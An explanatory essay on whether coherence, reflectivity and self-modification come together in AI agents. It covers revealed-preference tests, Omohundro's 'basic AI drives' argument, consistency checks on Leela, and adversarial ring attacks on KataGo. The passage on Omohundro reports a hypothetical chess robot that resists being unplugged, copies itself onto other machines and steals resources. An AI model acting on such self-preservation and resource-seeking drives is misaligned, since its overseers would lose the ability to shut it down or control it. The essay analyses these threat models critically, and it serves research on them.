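# Systems that have one of coherence, reflectivity or self-modification without the others

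## The three properties and the argument that they come together

Coherence, reflectivity and self-modification are properties that an agent, meaning any system that chooses actions, may have or lack. An agent is coherent if it chooses as if it had one stable ranking of outcomes and one set of beliefs. It is reflective if it represents itself, including its states, tendencies or future choices, and can reason with that representation. It modifies itself if its actions change the program, weights (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), instructions or goals that will produce its later actions. The ideas come from economics, decision theory and computer science, and arguments about what advanced AI will be like combine them.

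Some people who make those arguments expect the three properties to come together. They picture a machine with a definite goal that understands its own workings and rewrites itself to pursue the goal better. If they are right, evidence of one property is a warning about the other two. Otherwise, engineers might be able to build the property they want without the others. Chess programs, compilers, language models and people all look like cases of one property without another. But people use all three words loosely, so each word needs a definition and a test before we can tell whether these cases are genuine.

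### Coherence

The simplest requirement of coherence is transitivity, which means that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. The classic argument for it is the money pump. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) gives the example of a professor choosing among three contracts: A (full professor, $5,000), B (associate professor, $5,500) and C (assistant professor, $6,000). The professor prefers A to B and B to C for the prestige, but prefers C to A because the pay difference is so large. The professor starts with A and pays the dean a $20 bribe to swap it for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and a third $20 to swap B for A. The professor wanted each trade, but ends up with the original contract and $60 less.

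This professor looks only one trade ahead, but one who knows the dean's whole plan can work backwards from the end. If only the last swap costs money, the professor would pay $20 at that point to move from B to A, so accepting B at the second offer means ending up with A minus $20. The professor prefers C to that, and therefore takes C, stops there and loses nothing, even though the preferences are still circular.

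Gustafsson's reply is a pump that catches the far-sighted too. The dean asks for the money at the start: pay $20 now, keep A, and the matter is closed. If the professor refuses, the dean offers B in exchange for A, and if the professor refuses that, C. Work backwards again. At the last offer the professor would take C over A. The middle offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and the professor would take B. That makes the opening offer a choice between B and A minus $20, and the professor pays, although turning down all three offers would have kept A for free. (The reasoning assumes that the professor judges each decision only by the options still open. A professor who could resolve to refuse everything, and stick to it, would escape; Gustafsson argues that this way out has problems of its own.)

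Reflectivity, in the form of forecasting one's own choices, protects an incoherent agent from the simplest money pump. A system that never loses money to an exploiter may therefore have consistent preferences, or it may have circular preferences and good foresight. A tester has to look at the pattern of its choices to tell which.

Full coherence requires more than transitivity. Expected utility theory describes an agent whose preferences match a utility function, which gives each outcome a number. The agent ranks uncertain prospects by the average of these numbers, weighted by probability. Its preferences must meet further conditions, such as that it either prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them. Its beliefs must also fit together. Someone who pays 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it does not, has spent $1.20 on a certain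 dollar. In *Revealed Rationality*, the economist Andrews (2026) proposes to test AI models with theorems that make these ideas exact. One of them, due to Bruno de Finetti, is that stated probabilities avoid every sure loss of this kind if and only if a single probability measure fits them all.

The corresponding test for preferences uses purchases. If a buyer chose one bundle of goods when another was affordable, the choice reveals that the buyer likes the first at least as much. Purchases at different prices link these comparisons into chains. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) requires that if a chain runs from bundle x down to bundle y, the buyer never chose y when x cost strictly less than y. By Afriat's theorem, a set of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when some sensible utility function could have produced it.

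A buyer has 10 to spend on two goods. When the prices are 1 and 2, the buyer buys 2 units of the first good and 4 of the second, written (2,4). When the prices are 2 and 1, the buyer buys (4,2).

| Prices | Cost of (2,4) | Cost of (4,2) |
|---|---|---|
| (1,2) | 10, the buyer's choice | 8 |
| (2,1) | 8 | 10, the buyer's choice |

On the first occasion, the buyer could have bought (4,2) and used the remaining 2 to buy a little extra. If more is better, choosing (2,4) therefore means the buyer strictly prefers it to (4,2). By the same reasoning, the second choice means the buyer strictly prefers (4,2) to (2,4). No utility function can represent both preferences. The assumption that more is better matters because a buyer who was indifferent between everything could make any purchases without contradiction. Afriat's theorem rules out that case by assuming that for any bundle there is a slightly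 different one that the buyer would like more.

A pass-or-fail test treats small and large violations alike, so economists measure their severity, usually with the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI). An alternative counts as rejected only if it cost no more than a fraction *e* of what the buyer spent. Setting *e* to 1 gives the ordinary test. Lowering *e* discards comparisons, and the index is the value below which the contradiction disappears. In the example, the buyer spent 10 each time and the alternative cost 8, so the index is 0.8. Roughly, the buyer behaved like a consistent person willing to waste a fifth of the budget.

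Echenique, Lee and Shum, in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, measure the same behaviour by how much money a trader could extract from the buyer. A trader could buy (2,4) for 8 at the second set of prices and sell it to the buyer for 10 at the first, then do the reverse with (4,2). The profit is 4 on total spending of 20, or 20 percent. The two measures agree here, but they can differ. The efficiency index depends only on the purchase in a cycle where the buyer could have saved the smallest share by choosing the next bundle, while the money pump adds up the possible savings from every purchase. Echenique and colleagues construct a cycle of three purchases with a perfect index of 1 from which a trader could extract nearly everything the buyer spends. The example depends on alternatives that cost exactly the same as the bundle chosen. Andrews proves that such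 ties almost never occur when prices are drawn at random and the buyer always spends the whole budget, and a perfect index then means that GARP holds.

In two years of supermarket records for 494 American households, Echenique and colleagues found that 396 violated GARP at some point, but the typical violation was worth about 6 percent of food spending, small enough that errors in the recorded prices could explain it. So we can learn little from a violation until someone measures its size. A pass can be just as uninformative, because if incomes vary a lot and prices only a little, budgets rarely cross and even erratic buyers will seldom violate GARP.

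In every such test, the tester has to decide what counts as the same option. An agent that picks tea over coffee on Monday and coffee over tea on Tuesday seems inconsistent, but not if tea on Monday and tea on Tuesday count as different options. With enough freedom to redescribe outcomes, any set of choices could be made to look consistent. Gustafsson proposes treating two outcomes as different only if an agent could rationally care about the difference. Andrews has a more practical suggestion for language models, which is to fix one role, such as a shopper or a weather forecaster, and look for consistency within it.

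The other limit is that a pass shows only that the choices could have come from maximising some utility function. It does not show that the agent contains such a function or that its goals are good. Andrews emphasises that a model could satisfy every axiom and still have terrible beliefs and a terrible utility function.

### Reflectivity

There is no equivalent of GARP for reflectivity, and the word covers achievements of very different difficulty. It helps to separate three grades.

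The lowest is self-description. A program does this when it prints its version number, and so does a language model when it writes "I am a language model". Such statements are easy to check, but even true ones can come from a source other than the system's own workings. The programmer may have typed in the version number, and a language model has learned from a lot of text about language models. A self-description is evidence of reflectivity only if it draws on a self-model (the part of a system's picture of the world that represents the system itself) and the system can use it.

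Self-prediction requires more. A tester describes a situation, asks the system what it would choose there, then puts it in that situation and compares its choice with its prediction. If the system predicts its choices better than an outsider who has studied its past behaviour, it has privileged access, which is knowledge of itself that the record of that behaviour does not contain. Accuracy alone does not show privileged access, because the outsider might predict just as well. The professor who worked backwards through the dean's offers relied on self-prediction at every step.

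That professor's case also shows the limit of self-prediction. Asked for money up front, the professor correctly predicts every later choice and pays anyway, without ever considering that the circular ranking is the source of the trouble. Gustafsson notes that paying may well be reasonable given those preferences, and that the fault lies in the preferences. Finding that fault takes the highest grade, self-assessment, in which a system uses what it knows about itself to judge how it makes decisions. A test would have to plant or find a flaw in the system's decision rule, give the system the means to discover it, and then check whether its later decisions take it into account, because writing fluently about the flaw would only be self-description.

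A system should get separate credit for each of these grades, because the argument that the three properties come together depends on self-assessment, while much of the evidence people offer for reflectivity in existing systems concerns the two lower grades.

### Self-modification

Almost everything that learns changes itself in some sense, so a definition of self-modification has to be narrower than that to exclude systems such as spam filters. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) defines it as an agent's ability to alter the components that govern its own learning and decision-making. Everitt, Filan and colleagues give a formal version in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016). They describe an agent by its policy, the rule by which it picks its next action from everything that has happened so far. In their model, one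 part of every action affects the world and the other selects the policy that will choose the next action. In a variant of the model, the second part instead selects the utility function that the next policy will serve. An agent that always selects the policy it already has does not modify itself.

This definition excludes ordinary learning. Take Q-learning, a standard method in which a program keeps a table of how well each action has worked in each situation and adjusts the entries after every reward. Suppose the program finds food behind the left-hand door and begins to go left. Its table and behaviour have changed, but its policy has not, because the policy is a function of the whole history, and the original program already contained the rule that it should go left after a history in which the left-hand door led to food. Everitt and colleagues conclude that Q-learning and its relatives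 follow one policy throughout. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, does switch policies. It may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite will help, and that code includes the rule for choosing actions from its history.

A program that rewrites itself can also be described as a single fixed function, because its original code and the stream of observations together determine everything it will ever do. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) acknowledge something similar about learners that switch between update rules, since the whole sequence of switches still amounts to one learning procedure that depends on history. The line between self-modification and ordinary learning therefore depends on whether the system's own actions can change its rule for changing, not on whether a fixed function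 can describe the system. Nothing the Q-learning program does in its maze can alter the formula that adjusts its table.

Wang and colleagues then list what a system might alter: its update rule, the range of patterns it can represent, its architecture, the computing and memory it runs on, and the procedure by which it approves further changes. Their example is a learner that separates two classes of points with polynomials. If it changes how it looks for the best polynomial of a given degree, it still searches the same set of polynomials. If it raises the degree, it can represent boundaries that it couldn't before. They prove that this second kind of change can leave a learner unable to reliably learn tasks it could have learned at the start, when each change looks good on limited evidence and nothing caps the growth in what the learner can represent.

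Self-modification therefore need not be an improvement, and it need not be deliberate either. One example from Everitt and colleagues is a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its own computer. This counts as self-modification because the rover's action changed what will produce its later actions. Everitt and colleagues exclude changes that somebody else makes to the agent, and they treat tampering with the evidence or reward that reaches an agent as a separate problem.

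Self-modification is hard to judge when somebody else runs the training loop. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways in which an agent built on a language model can change. The agent can edit its scaffold, meaning the prompts, memory, tools and control code around the model, which is self-modification on any definition. Or it can generate answers, critiques or records of its attempts, which an external optimisation procedure then uses to update the model's weights. Ren and colleagues count both as self-improvement because the signal for the change comes from the agent's own activity. Under the definition used here, the external loop is borderline, because the agent's behaviour is a cause of the change but an engineer chose the procedure, started it and can stop it. It comes closer to self-modification as the agent gains control over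 what goes into the training data, when training runs and whether the result takes effect.

Ren and colleagues also exclude changes that vanish when a task ends. As a conversation grows longer, it changes what a language model does next, but the model starts afresh the next day. If the model saves itself a note that later sessions load, that is a lasting change to its instructions. So a tester should find the component that changed, trace the change to something the system did, and confirm that undoing the change restores the old behaviour.

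### Omohundro's argument

The best-known case for expecting the three properties together comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, a paper that appeared in conference proceedings in 2008, argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", by which he means tendencies that are present unless something explicitly counteracts them. In a talk from March 2008, whose transcript is Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he lays out the reasoning in an order that makes the links easy to see:

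1. A capable system that pursues a goal gains from improving itself. A faster algorithm or a better way of learning pays off in everything the system does afterwards.
2. Safe changes need self-understanding. A careless edit might alter the goal, and that damage would last just as long as an improvement would, so the system has reason to model itself in detail before it touches anything.
3. Future changes need explicit goals. Later versions will modify themselves too, and their changes will serve the present goal only if the present system has made clear what that goal is. The designers may have left it implicit in some complicated algorithm; the system has reason to write it down, in the end as a utility function.
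4. Self-inspection then removes exploitable inconsistencies. A system that examines its own structure can find its circular preferences and other irrationalities, and it gains by repairing them.

The first step brings in self-modification, the second reflectivity, and the last two lead to coherence. Omohundro illustrates inconsistency with a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and so drives in circles burning fuel. He points out that markets and natural selection also select against such preferences, but only when a competitor is exploiting them. A self-modifying machine that inspects itself can look for every weakness it might have, including those no competitor has found, instead of relying on slow outside pressure. This is why self-modification is so important to the argument.

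Omohundro's running example is a chess robot whose only goal is to play and win chess. He argues that unless its makers design it very carefully, it will resist being unplugged, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources. The robot is imaginary, and unlike an ordinary chess program, it knows that it has a plug and can reason about what happens if someone pulls it. Omohundro also defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, so he assumes a fair amount of coherence from the start. He does not expect restrictions to hold the process back for long, because a system without access to its own code might build a second agent to do what it cannot, or add a new layer of software that it is free to edit.

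Omohundro has stated the conclusion more strongly in some works than in others. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he describes rational systems as an "attracting surface" towards which self-improving systems move as they acquire resources. He is more guarded in his slides *Minds Making Minds* (2011), where his listed assumptions include that the mind sits outside the environment it acts on and that modifying itself uses resources. He also concedes there that full rationality takes too many resources, so real systems must often be irrational, though not arbitrarily so. Everitt and colleagues later proved that an agent's drive to preserve its goals depends on the agent anticipating the effects of a change to itself and judging them by its present goals.

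A contrary starting point entered the debate about AI risk in 2020. In place of a single kind of thing called an agent, it has six traits that together make a system goal-directed:

- self-awareness, an understanding that one is part of the world and affects it;
- planning, the consideration of many possible courses of action, including long ones;
- consequentialism, or choosing between plans by the value of their outcomes;
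- scale, meaning sensitivity to effects that are distant in space or time;
- coherence, here in the sense of being united internally behind one plan;
- flexibility in revising plans as circumstances change.

Each trait is a matter of degree, and a system may score high on some and low on others. A very sophisticated model of physics or language might not represent itself at all. People plan and know that they exist, but their impulses conflict with their considered aims. A satellite navigator that reroutes drivers around a traffic jam is slightly consequentialist but has little of the other traits.

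The two senses of coherence are not quite the same, since a divided mind could in principle make choices that pass GARP, and self-modification is not on the list of six traits. A deeper difference from Omohundro is that the six-trait view treats the traits as abilities that training has to develop, not as automatic results of high intelligence. The traits could still converge, because training in complex, competitive environments would favour several of them at once, companies have commercial reasons to want them, and a system that could modify itself would have an incentive to strengthen the ones it lacked. But on the six-trait view, finding some of the traits in a system does not justify assuming it has the rest.

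### Four versions of the bundling claim

The claim that the properties come together can mean at least four things. A dissociating case is a system that has one of the properties but lacks at least one of the others, and it has different implications for each meaning.

The claim that the three properties come together may be true by definition. Ren and colleagues open their survey by describing self-improvement as a capacity to inspect, evaluate and deliberately modify one's own mechanisms. That definition includes reflectivity, so a program that alters itself blindly does not qualify. A counterexample to a definitional claim need not exist, as long as it can be described without contradiction. The Mars rover shows that the definitions used here do not guarantee that the properties come together. But this dispute is about words, and settling it would not show what future systems will be like.

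A stronger claim is that no system could have one of the properties without the others, and that this isn't just true by definition. A single counterexample would refute this. If the claim is about logical necessity, the counterexample can be an idealised mathematical agent, even one that nobody could ever build. If it is about what engineering allows, the counterexample has to be a working system or one that could be built. People who hold either version often restrict it to systems above some level of ability, in which case a weak or narrow program cannot refute it.

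The third version, which Omohundro defends, is that the properties converge as capability grows. He makes the claim about almost all sufficiently powerful systems, and he describes tendencies that something may counteract. A simple program that has only coherence doesn't count against this version, because the claim is about what happens as systems become more capable. A highly capable system that still lacked some of the properties, despite having the means and opportunity to acquire them, would count against it, but a single case would show only that the tendency can fail. A sequence of increasingly capable systems in which the gap did not narrow would be stronger evidence.

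The last claim is that current training methods tend to produce the three properties together, perhaps because the same data and commercial pressures reward all of them. Settling this requires measurements across many systems. Arguments about an idealised agent have no bearing on it, and one real exception shows only that the properties do not always occur together. The claim could be true today and false after training methods change, and it could be true even if the necessity claim is false.

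The step of the argument that a system tests depends on which properties it lacks. Omohundro argues that self-modification leads to reflectivity, and reflectivity to coherence. A coherent system that never modifies itself does not contradict these later steps, although if it is capable enough, it raises the question of why it has not started to, as the first step predicts. A system that modifies itself with no model of what it is doing bears directly on the second step, from self-modification to reflectivity. One that examines itself thoroughly and still has circular preferences bears on the fourth, from reflectivity to coherence.

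## Chess and Go programs, which choose consistently without a model of themselves

Chess and Go programs are the usual example of coherence on its own. They play far better than any human, every move serves the same goal, and nothing suggests that they know they are programs. The best-studied design is AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017 for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). Researchers have closely examined two open-source programs that use much the same design, Leela Chess Zero (Leela for short) for chess and KataGo for Go. Their results support the claim that the programs choose consistently, but only within limits. Whether the programs lack a model of themselves depends partly on what counts as one.

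### How AlphaZero picks a move

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, combine a neural network with a search. Given a position, the network returns a probability for every legal move, which serves as a first guess at what to play. It also returns a single value between −1 and 1, which forecasts the result for the player to move: 1 is a win, 0 a draw and −1 a loss. The program then improves on the guess with a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search:

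1. From the current position, it follows one possible line of play. At each step it favours moves that the network rates as probable, that have led to high values so far, and that it has rarely tried.
2. When the line reaches a position that is new to the search, the network evaluates it.
3. That value enters the running average of every move along the line, with the sign reversed for the opponent's moves.
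4. After a set number of repetitions (800 per move during training), the program counts how often it tried each move from the current position. In a match, it plays the one it tried most.

The network starts with random weights and learns only from games that the program plays against itself. For each position in those games, the training procedure records the share of tries that the search gave each move, π, and the final result of the game, z. It then adjusts the weights θ to reduce

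(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

where v is the network's value, p is its list of move probabilities and c is a constant. The squared term is large when the forecast missed the result. The term with the logarithm is large when the network gave little probability to moves that the search went on to favour, and the last term keeps the weights small. A better network makes the search stronger, and a stronger search produces better games to learn from. After nine hours and 44 million games of chess, AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, and lost none.

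The single value pushes play towards consistency. Suppose a sharp attack wins 60 percent of the time and loses otherwise, while a quiet move leads to a certain draw. The attack is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and the quiet move 0, so the attack ranks higher, and a third move worth 0.1 has to fall between them. Ranking moves by a number rules out a cycle like the one in the professor's contracts. This is expected utility on a small scale, with the result of the game as the utility function. Training also links values across time, because it fits the value before a move and the value after it to the results of the same games.

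*Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (2026) notes that the same engine score can go with different mixes of wins, draws and losses, depending on the material left on the board. AlphaZero rates a position with a single number, and it gives zero to both a dead draw and a wild position with even chances. A player who needed a win to take first place in a tournament would care about the difference, but AlphaZero has no way to represent a tournament.

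The chess network's input is a set of 119 grids the size of the board. They show both sides' pieces in the current position and the seven before it, any repetitions, the player's colour, the move number, the castling rights and the number of moves without progress. The output covers 4,672 conceivable moves. Nothing in the input describes the program's code, the machine it runs on, later versions of the network or a person about to switch it off, and none of the outputs acts on them. Silver and colleagues allowed one minute per move and made the program resign once its estimated chance of winning fell to 5 percent, but the network's input included neither setting. Omohundro's chess robot, which can reason about its own plug, would need information about much more of the world.

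Training by self-play is a borderline case of self-modification, because the program's own games change its weights. But the search picks moves to win the current game, with some random noise for variety, and takes no account of how those moves will affect the next network. The weights stay fixed during a match.

### Checking Leela's consistency

*Learning to Play* (2026), a book on games and machine learning, puts the number of chess positions at about 10⁴⁷. A network learns from a tiny fraction of these and has to estimate the value of the rest, so it may give different values to two positions that should have the same one. Testing for this requires pairs of positions that are certainly equal in value. The rules of chess often establish that two positions are equivalent, whereas deciding this about options outside games takes judgement.

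Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, tested Leela in four ways:

- **Forced moves.** If a player has only one legal move, making it should not change the evaluation.
- **Recommended moves.** Nor should playing the move that Leela itself considers best.
- **Board transformations.** Without pawns or castling, the direction of the board is irrelevant, so rotating or reflecting it should change nothing.
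- **Position mirroring.** If White and Black swap their entire set-ups, the player to move should have the same prospects as before.

The tests used 200,000 artificial positions for the board transformations and 400,000 positions from a database of games for each of the other checks. Leela's search examined 400 positions for each evaluation, which is enough for superhuman play. The table shows how often two evaluations that should have matched differed by more than each threshold.

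| Check | >0.05 | >0.1 | >0.25 | >0.5 | >0.75 | >1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformations | 20.2% | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% | <0.01% |
| Recommended moves | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% | <0.01% |
| Forced moves | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% | <0.01% | <0.01% |
| Position mirroring | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.01% | <0.01% | 0% | 0% |

The figure of 20.2 percent overstates Leela's inconsistency. A shift of 0.05 is small on a scale from −1 to 1, pawnless positions like these are rare in real games, and Fluri and colleagues recorded the largest difference across seven transformations. The large failures are more troubling, though they made up only 0.02 percent of 200,000 positions, or about 40. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68 percent chance of winning and recommended moving a rook to e8. After that move, the estimate fell to zero because the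 move let White force checkmate.

Mirroring probably causes so little trouble because Leela's designers accounted for it in the network's input. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues explain in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) that the input always shows the board from the side of the player to move, so the network never has to learn that White and Black are equivalent. The input doesn't help with rotations in the same way. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that preceded AlphaZero, rotated or reflected the board at random during its search so that errors caused by the board's orientation would average out. Silver and colleagues dropped this step in AlphaZero because the rules of chess aren't symmetrical in general. Some of a program's consistency can therefore come from its designers' knowledge of the game.

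Searching also averages out errors, but slowly. When Fluri and colleagues gave Leela eight times as much search, the number of failures fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6. A genetic algorithm that bred positions to maximise the inconsistency found large failures much more often than random sampling did. With Leela searching 1,600 positions, between 0.08 and 0.2 percent of the algorithm's cases exceeded the 0.75 threshold, compared with 0.01 percent of the random ones. Stockfish, which uses a different kind of search, also failed some cases of every check.

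More recent work shows that the network's choice of move in a single position can conflict with its own evaluation of the resulting positions. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied Leela's network without any search, so it played the move it gave the highest probability. They collected 8,648 difficult puzzles in which an intermediate layer ranked the winning move first but the final output ranked another move first. In 97 percent of them, the network gave a higher value to the position after the winning move than to the position after the move it chose.

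In one puzzle, the winning move sacrifices a rook to win the opponent's queen. The network gives that move a probability of 32 percent and gives a quiet king move 53 percent. Yet it estimates a 99.5 percent chance of winning after the sacrifice and a 91 percent chance of losing after the king move. An agent that ranked moves by these estimates would choose the sacrifice over the king move.

Sandmann and colleagues trace most of these failures to a learned preference for safe play in the network's last layers. When they altered the network's activations to put less weight on the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7 percent of the puzzles. They chose the puzzles because the network had failed them, so the 97 percent figure does not describe ordinary play, and the full engine finds the right moves when it searches enough. The coherence of an AlphaZero-style program is therefore mostly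 a property of the network and search combined.

### Beating KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for mistakes that an opponent could exploit. They trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position, and did so during its own search to predict KataGo's replies. The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early when it played without search. Wang and colleagues blocked that trick, resumed the attack and found a more serious weakness.

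In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it while KataGo plays elsewhere. The adversary won 97 percent of 1,000 games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, enough to play well above the level of the best humans. It still won 72 percent of 50 games when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move. Training the adversary took about 14 percent of the computing used to train KataGo.

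The adversary plays Go badly enough to lose to amateurs. One of the paper's authors, a Go expert, studied its games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. The expert won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, and even won after giving it nine free stones, a head start with which a human professional would beat practically anyone.

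Amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals. This cycle of wins doesn't mean that KataGo has circular preferences. KataGo's forecasts are better evidence of incoherence. For most of a game it loses to the adversary, it puts its chance of winning above 99 percent, and the forecast often drops sharply only one move before the capture. A coherent forecaster can be wrong, but its value for a position should already reflect any legal move that lets the opponent win at once.

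Earlier in the game, KataGo's mistake may be partly about its opponent. KataGo learned to estimate its chance of winning from games against itself, and a copy with the same blind spot would rarely attack the ring. A forecast of 99 percent may therefore be about right for a game against a copy and badly wrong for this one.

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 percent of its training games from positions in which the attack was under way. The adversary's win rate fell steadily, and in one test it won none of 50 games. After more training, the adversary won 47 percent of games against the retrained network searching 4,096 positions per move.

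In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences more thoroughly. KataGo's December 2023 version, after a year of this retraining, never lost to the original adversary. A new adversary beat it in 65 percent of games with a different kind of ring, but this fell to 27 percent when KataGo searched 16 times as much, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research. Another adversary won 91 percent of games, when KataGo searched less, by getting it to give away two stones for nothing.

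For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, nine times. The final KataGo beat every earlier adversary. A new adversary, trained with less than 5 percent of the computing used to train that KataGo, won 81 percent of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but only 4 percent when it searched 4,096. The adversary from the last round did better against deep search, winning 42 percent of games at 65,536 positions per move. The third defence replaced KataGo's network with a different type, a vision transformer. The transformer version lost 78 percent of games to a ring attack.

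Retraining therefore protects KataGo from the attacks used in the retraining and makes new ones harder to develop. It has not taught KataGo the general point about rings, which people can easily explain to a novice. Tseng and colleagues ruled out one type of network as the cause and suspect self-play, since an opponent with identical habits gives a program little reason to explore. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) connects the problem to Zhou and Riis's argument that self-play can produce champions, which beat everyone they play, without producing experts, which can identify the correct move. Zhou and Riis expect this especially in games where the right move depends on a pattern across the whole board.

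Self-play is the closest KataGo comes to the self-inspection that Omohundro described, but it did not reveal the ring attack. Other people's programs found the attack, and KataGo's developer made the repairs.

### Planning ahead without search

A program that examines thousands of future positions clearly represents moves it might make later. It is less clear whether the network alone does so in the single pass that produces its first guess, because the network could rely on rules of thumb about the current position, such as that attacking two pieces at once is usually good.

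Jenner and colleagues tested whether Leela's network looks ahead, using about 22,500 puzzles that it solved and a weaker network did not. One puzzle begins with a knight sacrifice on g6. A pawn has to take the knight, and a rook then gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its choice of the knight move, although no piece goes there for another two turns.

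To find out, they ran the network on a slightly altered position and copied its activations for one square into the original run. Copying the activations for the square of the later move lowered the probability of the correct move far more than copying those for almost any other square. In one layer, the average effect was enough to cut that probability from 50 percent to 13 percent. They also found a component that carries information from the square of the later move back to the square of the immediate one. A simple decoder predicted where the piece would land two turns later with 92 percent accuracy, against 15 percent when they applied it to a network with random weights.

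Jenner and colleagues chose positions where look-ahead was likely and followed only one line of play in each. Cruz (2025) extended this work in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, finding information in the network about positions up to seven moves ahead and evidence that it considers several lines. How far ahead it looks varies greatly with the position. Sandmann and colleagues found the same look-ahead mechanisms active in the puzzles where Leela's final output was wrong, so a plan can be present in the network and have some influence without deciding the move.

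Planning also appears in programs that play Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in planning procedure. They decoded the agent's plans from its activations and changed its behaviour by editing those plans. The agent's method resembles a search that works forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at once. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) explains much of how such a network represents its future actions and extends a plan.

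Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found a plan that predicts the agent's actions about 50 steps in advance. They also noticed that the agent sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level. The network computes at every step, so the extra steps give it time to improve the plan before it makes a push it can't undo. They show that training rewards this habit.

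### Whether a plan is a self-model

Read literally, the definition of reflectivity covers Leela and the Sokoban agents, because their networks represent moves they will probably make, and those representations affect what they do now.

But the plan in the knight puzzle could just as well be about chess as about the program itself. It represents a rook going to h4 because that is the best move for any player. To find a self-model, a tester would have to separate what the program will do from what a good player should do. Someone who knows they play endgames badly will avoid exchanging pieces even when an exchange is objectively best. KataGo reliably mishandles rings of stones, yet it keeps building them. If it represented that weakness and could use the information, it should avoid building them.

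AlphaZero's network receives no information about how much search will follow, so it gives a position the same probabilities and value whether the search will examine one position or a million. The amount of search greatly affects how well the program will play the rest of the game, and a person short of time would simplify the position, but the network can't make that kind of adjustment. The search doesn't supply the missing information either. It uses the same network to play out both sides' future moves, and has no separate representation of which side is the program.

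The part of the network that produces the move probabilities is a better candidate for a self-model. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) describes this part as learning to predict how the search will distribute its tries. This looks like self-prediction, since one part of the program forecasts what the whole program will choose. In ordinary positions, the forecast alone is good enough to play strong chess.

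The forecast doesn't amount to privileged access, however. The network learns from a record of positions and search results, and an outsider could learn the same thing from the same record. The Leela network that Jenner and colleagues examined learned much as an outsider would, from searches that an earlier model had carried out, so it was trained to predict a different program. The program also can't use the forecast to reason about itself. The probabilities guide the search, which uses them the same way whether they came from its own past or another player's.

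The pacing in Sokoban is harder to dismiss as evidence of a self-model, because it improves the agent's own planning and a plan for moving boxes doesn't explain it. The agent might pace because it represents its plan as unfinished, which would be a small piece of a real self-model. It could also have been trained to pace in levels that look complicated, without representing its plan that way. A researcher could test this by finding a signal in the network that tracks how complete the plan is, then changing the signal while keeping the level the same. If the agent stopped pacing when the signal falsely marked the plan as finished, it would be using information about its own state.

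None of these programs comes close to assessing itself. Sandmann and colleagues compared the move Leela's network ranks first with the value the same network gives that move, and concluded that the network's last layers are too cautious. Leela has no process for doing this itself.

### A ranking that stops at the edge of the board

AlphaZero-style programs are approximately coherent. Most of their evaluations are nearly consistent with one another, and large violations are rare in normal play and become rarer with more search. An opponent who knows how to find the remaining violations can still exploit them repeatedly. If coherence required perfect consistency, these programs would lack it, but so would almost every real system.

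Their ranking also covers very little. AlphaZero can compare any two chess positions but almost nothing else, so it falls short of full coherence. It doesn't evaluate staying on or being switched off, so it isn't indifferent between them, which would mean giving both the same value. It also doesn't evaluate running on faster hardware or handing over to a better network.

These programs refute the claim that no system can be even approximately coherent without self-assessment or self-modification. They provide much less evidence about Omohundro's claim that capable systems tend to acquire all three properties. KataGo gets stronger as its search grows from one position per move to 10 million, and it comes no closer to changing its own code. But the only actions available to it are Go moves, so it has no way to change its code at any strength.

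## Ideal utility maximisers that ignore or misjudge themselves

Idealised agents can have far more freedom than a Go program. The best known is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000 as a definition of the most intelligent agent possible. AIXI can learn about any world that a computer program could simulate, and it has unlimited computing time. Researchers still use it as a reference point, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats it as the upper limit on machine intelligence.

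Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can compute its choices exactly, but a program that approximates it has learned to play noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error. AIXI's mathematical definition is still enough to settle whether coherence logically requires an agent to represent itself.

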